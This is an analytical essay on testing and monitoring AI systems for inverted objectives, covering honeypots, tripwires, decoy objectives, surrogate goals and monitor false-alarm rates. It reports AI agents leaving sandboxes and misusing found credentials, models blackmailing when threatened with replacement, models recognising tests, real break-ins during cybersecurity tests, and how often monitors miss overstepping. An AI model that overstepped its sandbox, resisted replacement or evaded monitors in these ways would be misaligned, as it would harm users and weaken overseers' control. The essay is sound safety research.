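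The test has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes, according to the news site Infobae. The bait is an important file, a credential or a service that imitates the internet. Some tasks can't be finished inside the sandbox. Messages urge the agent to search thoroughly, stress the stakes or add time pressure, but AI judges removed any that gave it permission to leave. An agent that gets out enters a second sandbox with no connection to the real world, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). O’Rahilly and Kaviani made the way out easy to find so that the test would measure whether the agent chose to leave, not how skilled it was.

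Siren separately counts whether an agent looks outside or tries to reach something there, whether it uses the bait, and whether it uses the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Anthropic calls the last of these "misaligned use".

Six models were tested without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The four most recent, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, crossed the boundary in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. Some press accounts confused the two measures. ETV Bharat, for example, gave the misuse figures as the share of the time that models "went rogue", although the recent models crossed the boundary far more often.

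If the four recent models have roughly the intended objective, reaching outside is poor evidence of a bad one, because even a system that reached outside every time would do so only three to five times as often as they do. Misuse could be much stronger evidence, with a maximum likelihood ratio between about 60 and 170. The actual ratio depends on how often a system with the bad objective would misuse the bait, and nobody has measured that for an inverted objective.

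Anthropic attributes some of the improvement from the older to the newer models to training that discourages them from crossing boundaries, but says this doesn't fully explain Mythos 5.2's result, Infobae reports. It also cautions that the rates do not estimate how often agents leave their sandboxes in real use. O'Rahilly and Kaviani built the scenarios to be tempting, while a customer's sandbox may have no easy way out and nothing useful beyond it.

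### Eager to finish

An agent that takes Siren's bait is probably too eager to complete its task, because the bait helps with that task. A system with an inverted objective would not want to do the task well, except perhaps as cover. If it wanted the credential, it would be for another purpose, such as destroying the files it was supposed to maintain.

In the typical case, as Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes it, the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, convinced that its task allows this. The researchers concluded that the model was putting its task ahead of security. The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* also attributes the behaviour to trying too hard rather than to malice.

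The effect of stating the rules is further evidence. O'Rahilly and Kaviani added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the agent's instructions, including one to stop and tell someone if the task required access the agent didn't have. The models then reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often. Clear rules should have this effect on an overeager agent that has misjudged what it may do. An openly inverted system should break the rules more often after reading them, because it could use them as a list of what its developers dislike.

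Running the same bait with and without a stated rule would test for inversion better than either version alone. A rise in violations after developers state the rule would be alarming even if the overall rate were low. A fall would be less conclusive, since a selfish system might obey the rule just because it suggests that someone is checking.

According to Clubic, with the rules in place, the recent models still reached outside in about 2 per cent of scenarios or less, but the older Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter. Misunderstanding can't easily explain Mythos 5's rate, though a strong drive to finish the task still can.

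The models also reached outside the sandbox less often when they had a tool for reporting the flaw to the people who ran it, which lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. When the researchers combined the rules, the reporting tools and a filter that checks each command, misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5. The researchers had tuned the filter on the same scenarios, so it may work less well on new ones. In two of the models, the completion rate for tasks that could be done inside the sandbox also fell by about nine percentage points.

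Earlier tests by Anthropic show that even a plainly harmful act can be a means to an ordinary end. Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email and looked for situations in which they would choose to do harm, such as blackmail, without being told to. Either a threat to the model, such as a plan to replace it, or a conflict between its goals and the company's direction was enough. The scenarios deliberately left the model no other way to avert the threat or achieve its goals.

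The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's comment that current systems are "generally not eager to cause harm" and prefer ethical methods when these are available. A system that minimised its developers' U would prefer the harmful method even when an ethical one worked just as well. Developers could test for this preference by making both methods available and equally easy. Choosing blackmail when a polite email would have worked is much stronger evidence of an inverted objective than choosing it when nothing else would have worked.

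### When a system suspects a test

Bait that separates malice from ambition is easy to recognise as bait, which is a serious weakness. Ordinary work often brings an agent near a password it shouldn't use, but almost nobody offers an office assistant the chance to hurt a stranger for no reason. The more an offer would reveal about an inverted objective, the more likely the system is to recognise it as a test.

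Anthropic declined to publish the full results of its extreme-scenario tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Earlier system cards had included scenarios meant to draw the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic explains the decision in the model's *System Card* (2025), in a passage that Willison quotes. The scenarios were many variants of only three stories, so Anthropic assumed that the model was suspicious even when it didn't say so. The company did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real extreme situation.

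Siren's scenarios are more ordinary, but Sonnet 5.5's written reasoning still raised the possibility of a test in 67 per cent of them. Clubic reports that the figure ranged from 43 to 67 per cent across the four recent models, compared with 29 and 36 per cent for the two earlier ones. The models that misused the bait least also raised this possibility most often. Anthropic doesn't know whether suspicion made them cautious or training produced both the caution and the suspicion.

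The suspicion that models voice can't account for the whole improvement. Suppose that voicing suspicion always prevented misuse, so that all of Sonnet 5.5's misuse occurred in the 33 per cent of scenarios where the model voiced none. Even if its overall rate was 1.6 per cent, the highest among the recent models, its rate in those scenarios would be about 5 per cent, still far below Mythos 5.1's 12.7 per cent. Unvoiced suspicion could account for more of the improvement, but nobody can measure how much from the model's written reasoning.

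Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. With the medical records, each refusal multiplied the odds of a bad objective by about 0.6. If ten trials were independent, ten refusals would cut those odds by a factor of more than 160. But suppose that half of all systems with a bad objective recognise this kind of bait and always refuse it. Ten refusals would then only halve the odds, and a thousand more would hardly lower them further, because nearly all the bad systems that had passed so far would be ones that always refuse. Developers would learn more from one new kind of bait than from a thousand more trials with the old one. A later section discusses why a system might hold back on purpose.

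Suspecting a test can also make a harmless system look bad. According to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, O'Rahilly said other experiments at Anthropic had unexpectedly shown that Claude may keep to its limits better when it takes a situation to be real than when it thinks it is being tested. This is reassuring about real use, but it makes test results harder to interpret, because if healthy systems take bait when they believe nothing is at stake, their rate of taking it rises and the likelihood ratio falls.

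Developers could ask the system afterwards whether it thought the situation was real, or analyse only the scenarios in which it voiced no suspicion. The second approach would leave about 560 of Siren's 1,700 scenarios for Sonnet 5.5. By the rule of three, a model that never took the bait in 560 trials would probably have a true rate of taking it below about half a per cent. That bound would be useful for comparing models, but it is much too weak a guarantee against a catastrophic state.

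### Honest dealing

Developers who use a honeypot deceive the system into believing that the folder, the credential or the stranger is real. Some people think this is objectionable even if AIs can't be wronged, because developers may one day need a system to believe them.

Suppose an engineer finds that an agent has strayed from a training exercise into a hospital's live network. She tells it that the patients are real and that it must stop. If the agent has seen hundreds of staged emergencies with the same wording, it has good reason to treat this one as staged too. Developers also publish descriptions of their honeypots, so even a model that has never faced one may have learned about them from its training text.

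The problem of telling exercises from reality has already come up in practice. According to Clubic, Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real companies during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error at a partner company. The agents had internet access when they should have had none.

The main argument for honeypots is that the alternative may be worse, because nobody should test whether a system would harm people by giving it the chance to harm a real person. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it cares about being honest with the model but has to weigh this against the need to test it in artificial scenarios where a real test would be dangerous or impractical. It also says it hopes to find ways to let Claude trust Anthropic when it matters.

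Companies that send their staff fake scam emails face a milder version of the same conflict. Many tell employees that drills take place but not when. Developers could do the same with an AI system, so that no individual test breaks a promise. But a general warning makes the system more suspicious everywhere, which makes every refusal weaker evidence of what it wants. Developers could also reserve one channel in which they never deceive the system, and use it only for warnings and promises that matter. This would work only if the system could verify that a message came through the channel, and if the developers never tested it there.

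A third option is to use temptations that arise by accident, which require no deception. Anthropic found the three break-ins by scanning roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The scan missed some records, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A scan like this shows what models did when the stakes were real, whether or not the models believed they were. But developers can't choose the bait, and accidents mostly give systems access they shouldn't have. Accidents rarely give a system a chance to hurt someone when it has nothing to gain or lose, so developers who want to test for an inverted objective would still have to set up that situation deliberately.

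## The danger of describing the worst outcome

Developers have to describe the outcome they most want to avoid in order to bait a honeypot for an inverted system or train a detector to recognise a catastrophic state. An inverted system seeks that outcome, so an accurate description could help it. The description could also help someone who wants to threaten the AI or its owners.

### Yudkowsky's principle of separation

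Yudkowsky proposes that developers keep an AI's design far from any design that would cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, meaning one worse than everyone dying quickly. Two designs are close, in his sense, if a simple error turns one into the other. An AI that maximises an exact statement of human values is close to one that minimises it, and an AI without such a statement is far from both.

An exact V is dangerous even if no error occurs. Someone who wants money or power from the AI can threaten to bring about whatever the AI ranks last. If that is torment, then torment is the most effective threat, and some people or AIs that make the threat may carry it out.

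The principle depends on torment being a much narrower target than extinction. Yudkowsky thinks developers can't keep a powerful AI far from causing extinction, because any AI strong enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed. They can only try to prevent those failures. But they can keep the AI far from causing torment by leaving out the information that identifies torment, and this protects people even if other precautions fail.

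He concludes that the first advanced AIs should carry out limited tasks and contain no complete statement of human values. Developers should not tell them to learn one either, because an AI that learns everything people value also learns what they dread most.

The principle is hard to apply to language models, which learn from text full of war, torture and cruelty. They have this information even if developers leave it out of the reward, although developers can still choose whether the objective refers to it. Leaving it out also doesn't prevent every terrible outcome. In the near miss where an AI fills the world with minds it wrongly believes are happy, nothing in its design singles out suffering.

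A tripwire can undo the separation between an AI's objective and the worst outcome. Suppose developers keep torment out of the objective but train a detector on thousands of descriptions of it, so that the detector can halt the AI in time. If the detector's only function is to trigger the halt, the AI would come to seek torment only if someone connected the detector's score to its training and the sign was wrong, so that training rewarded torment. If each mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in a million. If the developers use the score as a penalty during training, they have already made the connection, so the chance is 1 in 1,000.

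### A toxicity penalty turned into a reward

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, once made this reversal on purpose. Their software proposes new molecules and scores them, adding points for predicted medical effect and subtracting them for predicted toxicity. When the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited the company to discuss how others might misuse its technology, the researchers changed the toxicity penalty into a reward.

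*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which Ekins published with Fabio Urbina and two other colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, describes the experiment. In less than six hours, on a server owned by the company Ekins runs, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that others would be even more toxic. Ekins and his colleagues write that before the invitation they had never considered the possibility of misuse.

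The researchers had flipped the sign of one term in a sum, as in the earlier example where happiness minus suffering became happiness plus suffering. The toxicity predictor was meant to make medicines safer. A less accurate predictor would have let more harmful drugs through, but it would also have guided the reversed search less well.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, describes such methods as "indifferent to the sign of the objective" they optimise. The experiment shows that the reversal was easy and the search productive. Nobody made any of the molecules, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out, so the toxicity of the new ones remains a prediction. The researchers also reversed the term deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by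 accident.

Publishing the result raised the same problem. Ekins and his colleagues left out some details of their method, the journal's editor and reviewers removed more, and publication took five months. Ekins still asks whether they should have done the work at all. Developers of tripwires face a similar problem in deciding how much to publish about what their tripwires detect.

### Detectors that can induce what they detect

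Researchers can use the direction from a probe to read a network, and they can also steer the network by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations while it runs. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and that steering a model towards the feature made it more misaligned, while steering it away made it less so.

In the earlier probe example, activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2 gave a weighted sum of 1.6, above the threshold of 1. Subtracting twice the weights from the activations gives 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1, and the sum falls to 0.62, below the threshold. Adding twice the weights gives 3.2, −1.6 and 0.9, and the sum rises to 2.58. Developers can therefore use the same three weights to detect the trait, suppress it or strengthen it.

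A probe that only reads activations doesn't change the model. The risk arises when developers also use the malice direction it detects to correct the model, for example by subtracting that direction from the activations every time the model runs. A sign error would then add malice to every reply, leaving the model less safe than it was without the correction.

Publishing a probe for an open model also lets others induce the trait. This probably adds little danger of deliberate misuse, because anyone who can steer an open model can also fine-tune it on bad advice, which causes emergent misalignment without a probe. The risk of an accidental reversal is a better reason than misuse for developers to keep detection and correction in separate code.

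### A decoy as the worst outcome

Developers might be able to keep an exact V and still avoid torment if the objective ranked something harmless even lower than torment. Yudkowsky considers an objective U = V + W, in which the *decoy term* W makes the worst possible thing a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If an error flips the sign of U, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which still kills everyone but torments nobody.

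The table uses the invented scores from earlier, where V is happiness minus suffering. W subtracts up to 1,000 points, depending on how much of the world consists of coded paper.

| World | V | W | No error: V + W | All of U flipped: −V − W | Only V flipped: −V + W | Only W flipped: V − W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Torment | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |
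| All coded paper | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

In each column, the system chooses the world with the highest score. The decoy works when the whole of U flips, because paper then scores 1,000 and torment only 100. It fails when only V flips, because the system still avoids paper and torment scores highest. The decoy also creates a new way to fail. If only W flips, a system with good values covers the world in paper, whereas without the decoy it would have produced a flourishing world.

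A flip of V alone is quite plausible. If V comes from human ratings and a programmer writes W by hand, swapped labels will reverse V and leave W intact. Developers could reduce this risk by having people rate the decoy along with everything else, so that the same swap would reverse both. But a swap in only one contractor's batch would reverse only the ratings in that batch, so a decoy rated elsewhere would keep its correct sign.

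The penalty also has to grow with the amount of paper. If W subtracted 1,000 points for the first sheet and nothing for the rest, a fully flipped system would print one sheet for 1,000 points, then use the rest of the world's resources to torment people for another 100. The decoy protects people only if the flipped system always gains more points by making more paper than by using the same resources to hurt them.

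Yudkowsky doesn't think the decoy would survive in an AI that can rewrite its own objective. Nobody would make the coded paper if U didn't mention it, so the AI can best prevent the paper by deleting W from its successor's objective. Suppose the AI expects a 1 in 10,000 chance that a later error will flip its successor's whole objective. If the successor has W, the flip leads to paper, which the AI currently scores at −1,000, so the risk contributes −0.1 to its expected score. Without W, the flip leads to torment, which the AI currently scores at −100, so the risk contributes only −0.01. The AI therefore deletes W. The decoy can only work if the AI ranks it below torment, and an AI with that ranking would rather risk torment than the decoy.

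Yudkowsky's fix is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would no longer prevent the event, so the AI has a reason to keep it. Suppose the AI would lose 1 point if nothing prevented such events, and preventing them takes effort worth 0.1 points. The AI then loses 0.2 points by keeping W, half of that from the risk of a flip, and 1.01 points by deleting it.

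However, W needs the right weight. If W is too heavy, the AI neglects people to guard against harmless events, and if the events lower its utility too little, it still deletes W. A clever AI might also build a machine to prevent the events and then delete W. Yudkowsky offers the repair only as a "patch to the patch" and prefers to leave the worst outcomes out of the AI altogether.

Today's developers control the reward during training, so the model can't delete a decoy from it. A decoy might then be useful mainly for detecting an inverted reward. If OpenAI's labellers had ranked passages about turnips below even the explicit ones, GPT-2 would have learned to write about turnips instead of producing obscenity when the sign flipped. A program that counted the word "turnip" could then have halted the run while the researchers slept.

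A random code would have worked less well than turnips, because the KL penalty discourages a model from specialising in text that it almost never wrote originally. The decoy therefore has to be a subject the model already writes about occasionally, and a healthy model will learn to avoid it.

Developers could also use the decoy as bait. The honeypots in the previous section had to offer the system a chance to hurt someone, which it could easily recognise as a test. A chance to write about turnips looks innocent and harms nobody. A model trained with the correct sign would avoid the subject, and one whose whole objective had flipped would pursue it. But if only V had flipped, the model would also avoid turnips, so this honeypot can't replace the others.

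### Surrogate goals

A decoy can also protect against threats, as Baumann explains in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Suppose Alice has already changed her values so that she also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he only makes a harmless ball of metal. Baumann calls the added value a *surrogate goal*.

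Bob has to believe that Alice really dreads the sphere. Threatening to make it should also be about as attractive to him as threatening her life. If making the sphere is much harder than killing her, he will go back to death threats, and if it is much easier, she will face more threats than before. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a main obstacle, because usually at least one side will not know exactly how attractive each threat is.

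Protection against a sign flip is simpler in this respect, because there is no opponent to convince. But Baumann also suggests that the surrogate goal could stay dormant until someone makes a threat, so that it never interferes with Alice's ordinary life. That wouldn't work for a sign flip, which isn't a threat and so wouldn't activate the surrogate goal.

Baumann accepts that an AI might want to delete its surrogate goal or replace it with another, but he doesn't think this problem is insurmountable. One solution would be for the AI to value keeping its changed objective, though he acknowledges that it is unclear how to build in such a commitment, since the AI might later have good reasons to change. The commitment would also give the AI a reason to resist when developers who rely on tripwires try to correct its objective and restart it after an alarm.

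*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) states the idea mathematically. In its example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it with an army or hold back. The table gives each outcome's value to country A, then to country B.

| | B demands | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
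| A holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The governments don't know what their representatives will do, but they can change the instructions. Each tells its representative to send only an unarmed leader, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, two leaders now make rival claims in the desert. That outcome is worth 1 to each country instead of −3. Each government gives these instructions only if the other does the same, because an army could easily take the desert from an unarmed leader.

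Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that is certain to leave no player worse off. They assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that the representatives play games with the same structure the same way. Then the governments don't need to know how likely war is. If each representative demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in one solution of the game, war would break out one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1.

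Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large game. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) also let players pay each other or destroy some of their own winnings. In randomly generated games, these options, especially payments, made improvements larger and more common. All this work is about conflict between players with sound objectives, so it doesn't show that a decoy would protect against a sign error.

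Researchers have also tried to give surrogate goals to language models. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement. In the first version, it threatens to spend money spreading rumours about him if he refuses. In the second, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it would to the first.

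Telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a method that used three prompts. The first told the model to check whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, the second to rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and the third to respond to the rewritten version.

Oesterheld and colleagues also checked whether their methods changed how the models treated burning money when nobody was making a threat. In 1,216 scenarios of this kind, the three-prompt method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The three-prompt method has so few side effects because the surrogate goal exists only in the surrounding program and the model never acquires it. For the same reason, the method would not protect against a sign flip. An error that inverted the model's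 objective would turn the model towards burning money only if the surrogate goal were part of the reward.

Baumann also discusses objectives that need no harmless object. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had asked whether any objective gives good results when maximised and no bad ones when minimised. Armstrong answered that developers could pick two excellent worlds, score one at 1 and the other at −1, and give everything else 0. A system working as intended would aim for the first, and a flipped one for the second. If the two worlds differed only in the colour of their flags, the colour would show whether the objective had flipped. But torment and ordinary life both score 0, so a system that couldn't reach either excellent world would have no reason to prefer ordinary life to torment.

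### Detecting danger with less information

Developers can also avoid the need for a decoy by giving an AI less detail about the worst outcomes. Yudkowsky suggests that people who label examples for an AI use a single label for death and everything worse. In the table of invented worlds, an empty world, a world of paperclips and a world of torment would then all score 0. An inverted system would be indifferent among them and would presumably choose whichever took the least work. Killing people takes less work than keeping them alive to suffer.

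For a tripwire, the single label works almost as well as separate labels would, because developers want a halt in all of these cases. But with a single label, they can't make the alarm more sensitive to torment than to extinction. After a halt, they also can't tell from the alarm which of the two the system was approaching, and an approach to torment would have been a strong clue that a sign had flipped.

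The drawback is greater if the AI uses the same label to make decisions. A reader of Yudkowsky's page objected that an AI forced to choose between extinction and something worse would have no preference. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they dread, because values are comparative. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that state with pain.

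Giving suffering and death the same label may not stop a network from scoring them differently. If examples with more suffering are usually labeled bad, the network can extrapolate and give extreme suffering the lowest score. Developers can set a minimum score so that nothing ranks below extinction. This minimum protects against a later sign error, such as a reversed sort order, but not against an earlier one, such as swapped labels.

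A monitor that sounds an alarm at any unapproved effect doesn't need a description of catastrophe. Yudkowsky's preferred design is an AI that avoids all effects on the world except those its operators have approved, and a monitor can use the same list of approved effects. Suppose a hospital has approved a robot to carry trays and use the lifts. If the robot opens a medicine cabinet, the alarm sounds, even though the monitor contains no description of poisoning. If a sign error made the robot seek unapproved effects, it would have countless effects to choose from, and very few of them would be among the worst.

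This alarm can't distinguish a serious danger, such as the robot opening the medicine cabinet, from a trivial one, such as holding a door for a visitor, and most of what it reports will be harmless. It also misses harm that the robot does by approved means, and an inverted robot could do a great deal of damage that way, for example by taking patients food they are allergic to.

When a danger is too specific for a general alarm to catch, developers can describe it fully in a detector and keep that detector away from the system. They run it on a separate computer and never use its score in training or let the system consult it. The system therefore can't learn from the score what to avoid or use it to check its plans. In the drug-discovery case, this would have meant testing molecules for toxicity only after the search, so the software would have wasted time on molecules that were bound to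 fail.

Someone with access to both programs could still connect them, so access to the detector also needs to be restricted. Ekins recommends waiting lists and controlled interfaces for such software. A controlled interface can still reveal the catastrophic state if it returns a detailed score. Suppose the state consists of 30 yes-or-no conditions, and the detector reports how many of them a proposed state meets. A user can find the catastrophic state in 31 queries by changing one condition at a time and keeping each change that raises the score. If the detector instead reports only whether all 30 conditions hold, the user may have to try more than a billion combinations.

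A monitor that reports only whether the catastrophic state has arrived gives no early warning. A more detailed score can trigger a halt while the catastrophe is still preventable. Developers can resolve most of the conflict between early warning and secrecy by keeping that score inside the monitor and letting outsiders see only the halt.

Developers might also keep descriptions of dangerous AI out of a model's training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how such text affects behaviour. When documents about misaligned AIs made up about 1 per cent of the training text, the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions rose from 45 to 51 per cent. Filtering out text about AI lowered the rate, but adding examples of AIs behaving well worked far better than filtering alone. A model that had read nothing about dangerous AI would also be less useful to developers who wanted its help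 recognising a dangerous AI.

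## False alarms and the decision to halt

A tripwire for inverted objectives would monitor healthy systems nearly all the time, so even a very accurate tripwire would raise many more false alarms than true ones. Developers would then have to decide whether to halt a system that is probably fine.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, for illustration, that one training run in 100,000 produces an inverted objective. Nobody knows the real rate. Suppose also that a sensor catches 99 per cent of the inverted runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the healthy ones. The table shows the results over ten million runs.

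| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted runs | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Healthy runs | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms are true, so a run that raises an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being inverted. The developers need this figure, which is easy to confuse with the 99 per cent chance that an inverted run raises an alarm. The two differ because the first also depends on the *base rate*, or how common inversion is among all runs.

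The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 990 (a 99 per cent detection rate divided by a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate), so an alarm raises the odds of inversion from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would hardly change this result. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would help much more, raising the probability of inversion after an alarm to about 9 per cent.

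The base rate also differs between runs. If an engineer has just edited the code that handles the reward, as happened with GPT-2, the developers might put the chance of inversion at 1 in 1,000. The same alarm would then raise that chance to about 50 per cent. Developers can take alarms more seriously after such an edit without changing the sensor.

### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the first sensor compares a chatbot's choices with people's, and the developers add a probe that is equally accurate. If the two make errors independently, the probe also raises an alarm on 98 of the 99 inverted runs that the comparison caught, but on only 10 of the 10,000 healthy ones. When both raise an alarm, the chance that the run is inverted is 98 in 108, or about 91 per cent. But requiring both alarms means missing two inverted runs in 100 instead of one.

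Real sensors seldom make errors independently, because whatever causes an error in one often causes an error in the other. A healthy chatbot helping with a crime novel writes threats, which could trigger both sensors. The developers may also have built both from the same examples, including the same wrong labels. In the next table, some of the healthy runs that trigger the comparison are certain to trigger the probe too, and the rest trigger it at the usual rate of 0.1 per cent.

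| Share of the comparison's false alarms that the probe is certain to repeat | Healthy runs that trigger both | Chance of inversion when both sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 110 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,009 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,005 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 1% |

With an overlap of 1 per cent, a double alarm is more likely to be false than real. Developers would struggle to detect an overlap that small, because they would need to examine several hundred of the comparison's false alarms. Producing that many would take several hundred thousand healthy runs.

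Sensors that monitor different things should make fewer of the same errors. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that Anthropic built to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found that a probe on the model's activations and a classifier on the text seemed to pick up complementary signals, so combining them could work better than using either alone. But if developers train both on the same reversed labels, both could miss the same inverted system.

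### The halting rule

Let p be the chance, given the alarm, that the objective is inverted. Let L be the loss that a halt would avert if it is, and C the cost of halting a healthy run. If the developers let the run continue, they expect to lose p × L on average. If they halt it, they expect to lose (1 − p) × C. They should therefore halt when

pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as L/C > (1 − p)/p.

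When p is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 99, so the loss has to be at least about 100 times the cost of stopping to justify a halt. If a halt costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, it is worthwhile if it averts a loss of more than about $2 million. An agent that controls a bank's payments could easily do that much damage, though a rude chatbot might not. When p is 91 per cent, a halt is worthwhile even if the loss is only about a tenth of the cost of stopping.

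L includes only the harm that the halt would prevent. If the halt would come too late half the time, L is half the total damage. C can be larger than the loss of one morning's work, because a team that gets many false alarms may disconnect the tripwire.

### When the loss is almost unlimited

Some people would treat the loss from a catastrophic state as almost infinite. The rule then requires a halt however small p is, even if the sensor has raised no alarm. In the illustration, one of the 9,989,901 runs without an alarm is inverted, so each has about a 1 in 10 million chance of inversion. The sensor therefore affects the decision only if L is between about 100 and 10 million times C. Developers should ignore its alarms if L is below that range and stop every run if L is above it.

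This is another version of Pascal's mugging. A halt can also cause enormous losses, for instance if the system was cooling a reactor or if the delay lets a careless competitor build a dangerous AI first. If both L and C are infinite, the rule doesn't determine whether to halt.

Developers could instead decide in advance how many misses they will accept, then choose the sensor and threshold that meet this limit with the fewest false alarms. The sensor in the illustration would just meet a limit of one undetected inversion in ten million runs. Choosing the limit still requires a judgement about how bad the catastrophe would be, but people can debate the limit before the run starts, when nobody is under pressure to keep the run going.

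### False-alarm rates of working monitors

Companies have begun to publish error rates for monitors they run on real traffic, though none is designed to detect inverted objectives. One monitor checks commands from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before they run, to block destructive actions the user didn't request. Anthropic gives its own figures for this monitor in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests alarms meant to sound when the kind of text reaching a safety classifier changes.

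| Source | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% (0.38% for a 2025 version) | All flagged exchanges in real traffic, including any correctly flagged |
| Anthropic | 0.4% | Harmless commands blocked, in a sample of 10,000 commands from its own staff's work |
| *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* | 5.6% (2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier) | Unchanged streams of text that triggered an alarm |
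| BestHub | 19.8% | Harmless actions blocked, out of 111 in test scenarios |

These rates are not directly comparable. The 0.05 per cent is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of traffic, since some of the flagged exchanges were presumably dangerous. The 0.1 per cent in the illustration therefore seems achievable, at least for a narrow and well-defined danger.

The false-alarm rates of 0.4 and 19.8 per cent are both for the Claude Code monitor, so the choice of test cases can change a rate about fiftyfold. Anthropic reports that the monitor missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, while in the stress test it missed 81 per cent of 142 cases. Part of the gap arises because the stress test also counted actions that never reach the monitor's classifier. Among actions that did reach the classifier, the monitor missed 70.3 per cent, but false alarms rose to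 31.9 per cent. Because Anthropic's miss rate is based on only 52 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

The Claude Code monitor works in two stages. A quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower check reviews whatever was flagged. The quick check alone flags 8.5 per cent of harmless commands and misses 6.6 per cent of cases of overstepping. Adding the slower check cuts false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raises misses to 17 per cent, because both stages must flag a command before the monitor blocks it. The two stages receive the same input apart from the final instruction, so they are far from independent.

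A low false-alarm rate per command can also make a false alarm likely over a long run. At 0.4 per cent, an agent that issues 200 commands would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers measured false alarms separately on ordinary traffic, long documents and harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as questions from people defending a network. When setting the threshold, they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary harmless requests. Developers of a tripwire could also measure false alarms separately for different kinds of text, since a sensor that works well on everyday conversation may raise constant false alarms on crime fiction.

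### When people stop heeding alarms

A person who reviews every alarm in the illustration will see about 100 false alarms for each true one. Claude Code users face a similar situation when its monitor is off, because it asks them to approve risky commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans much more carefully.

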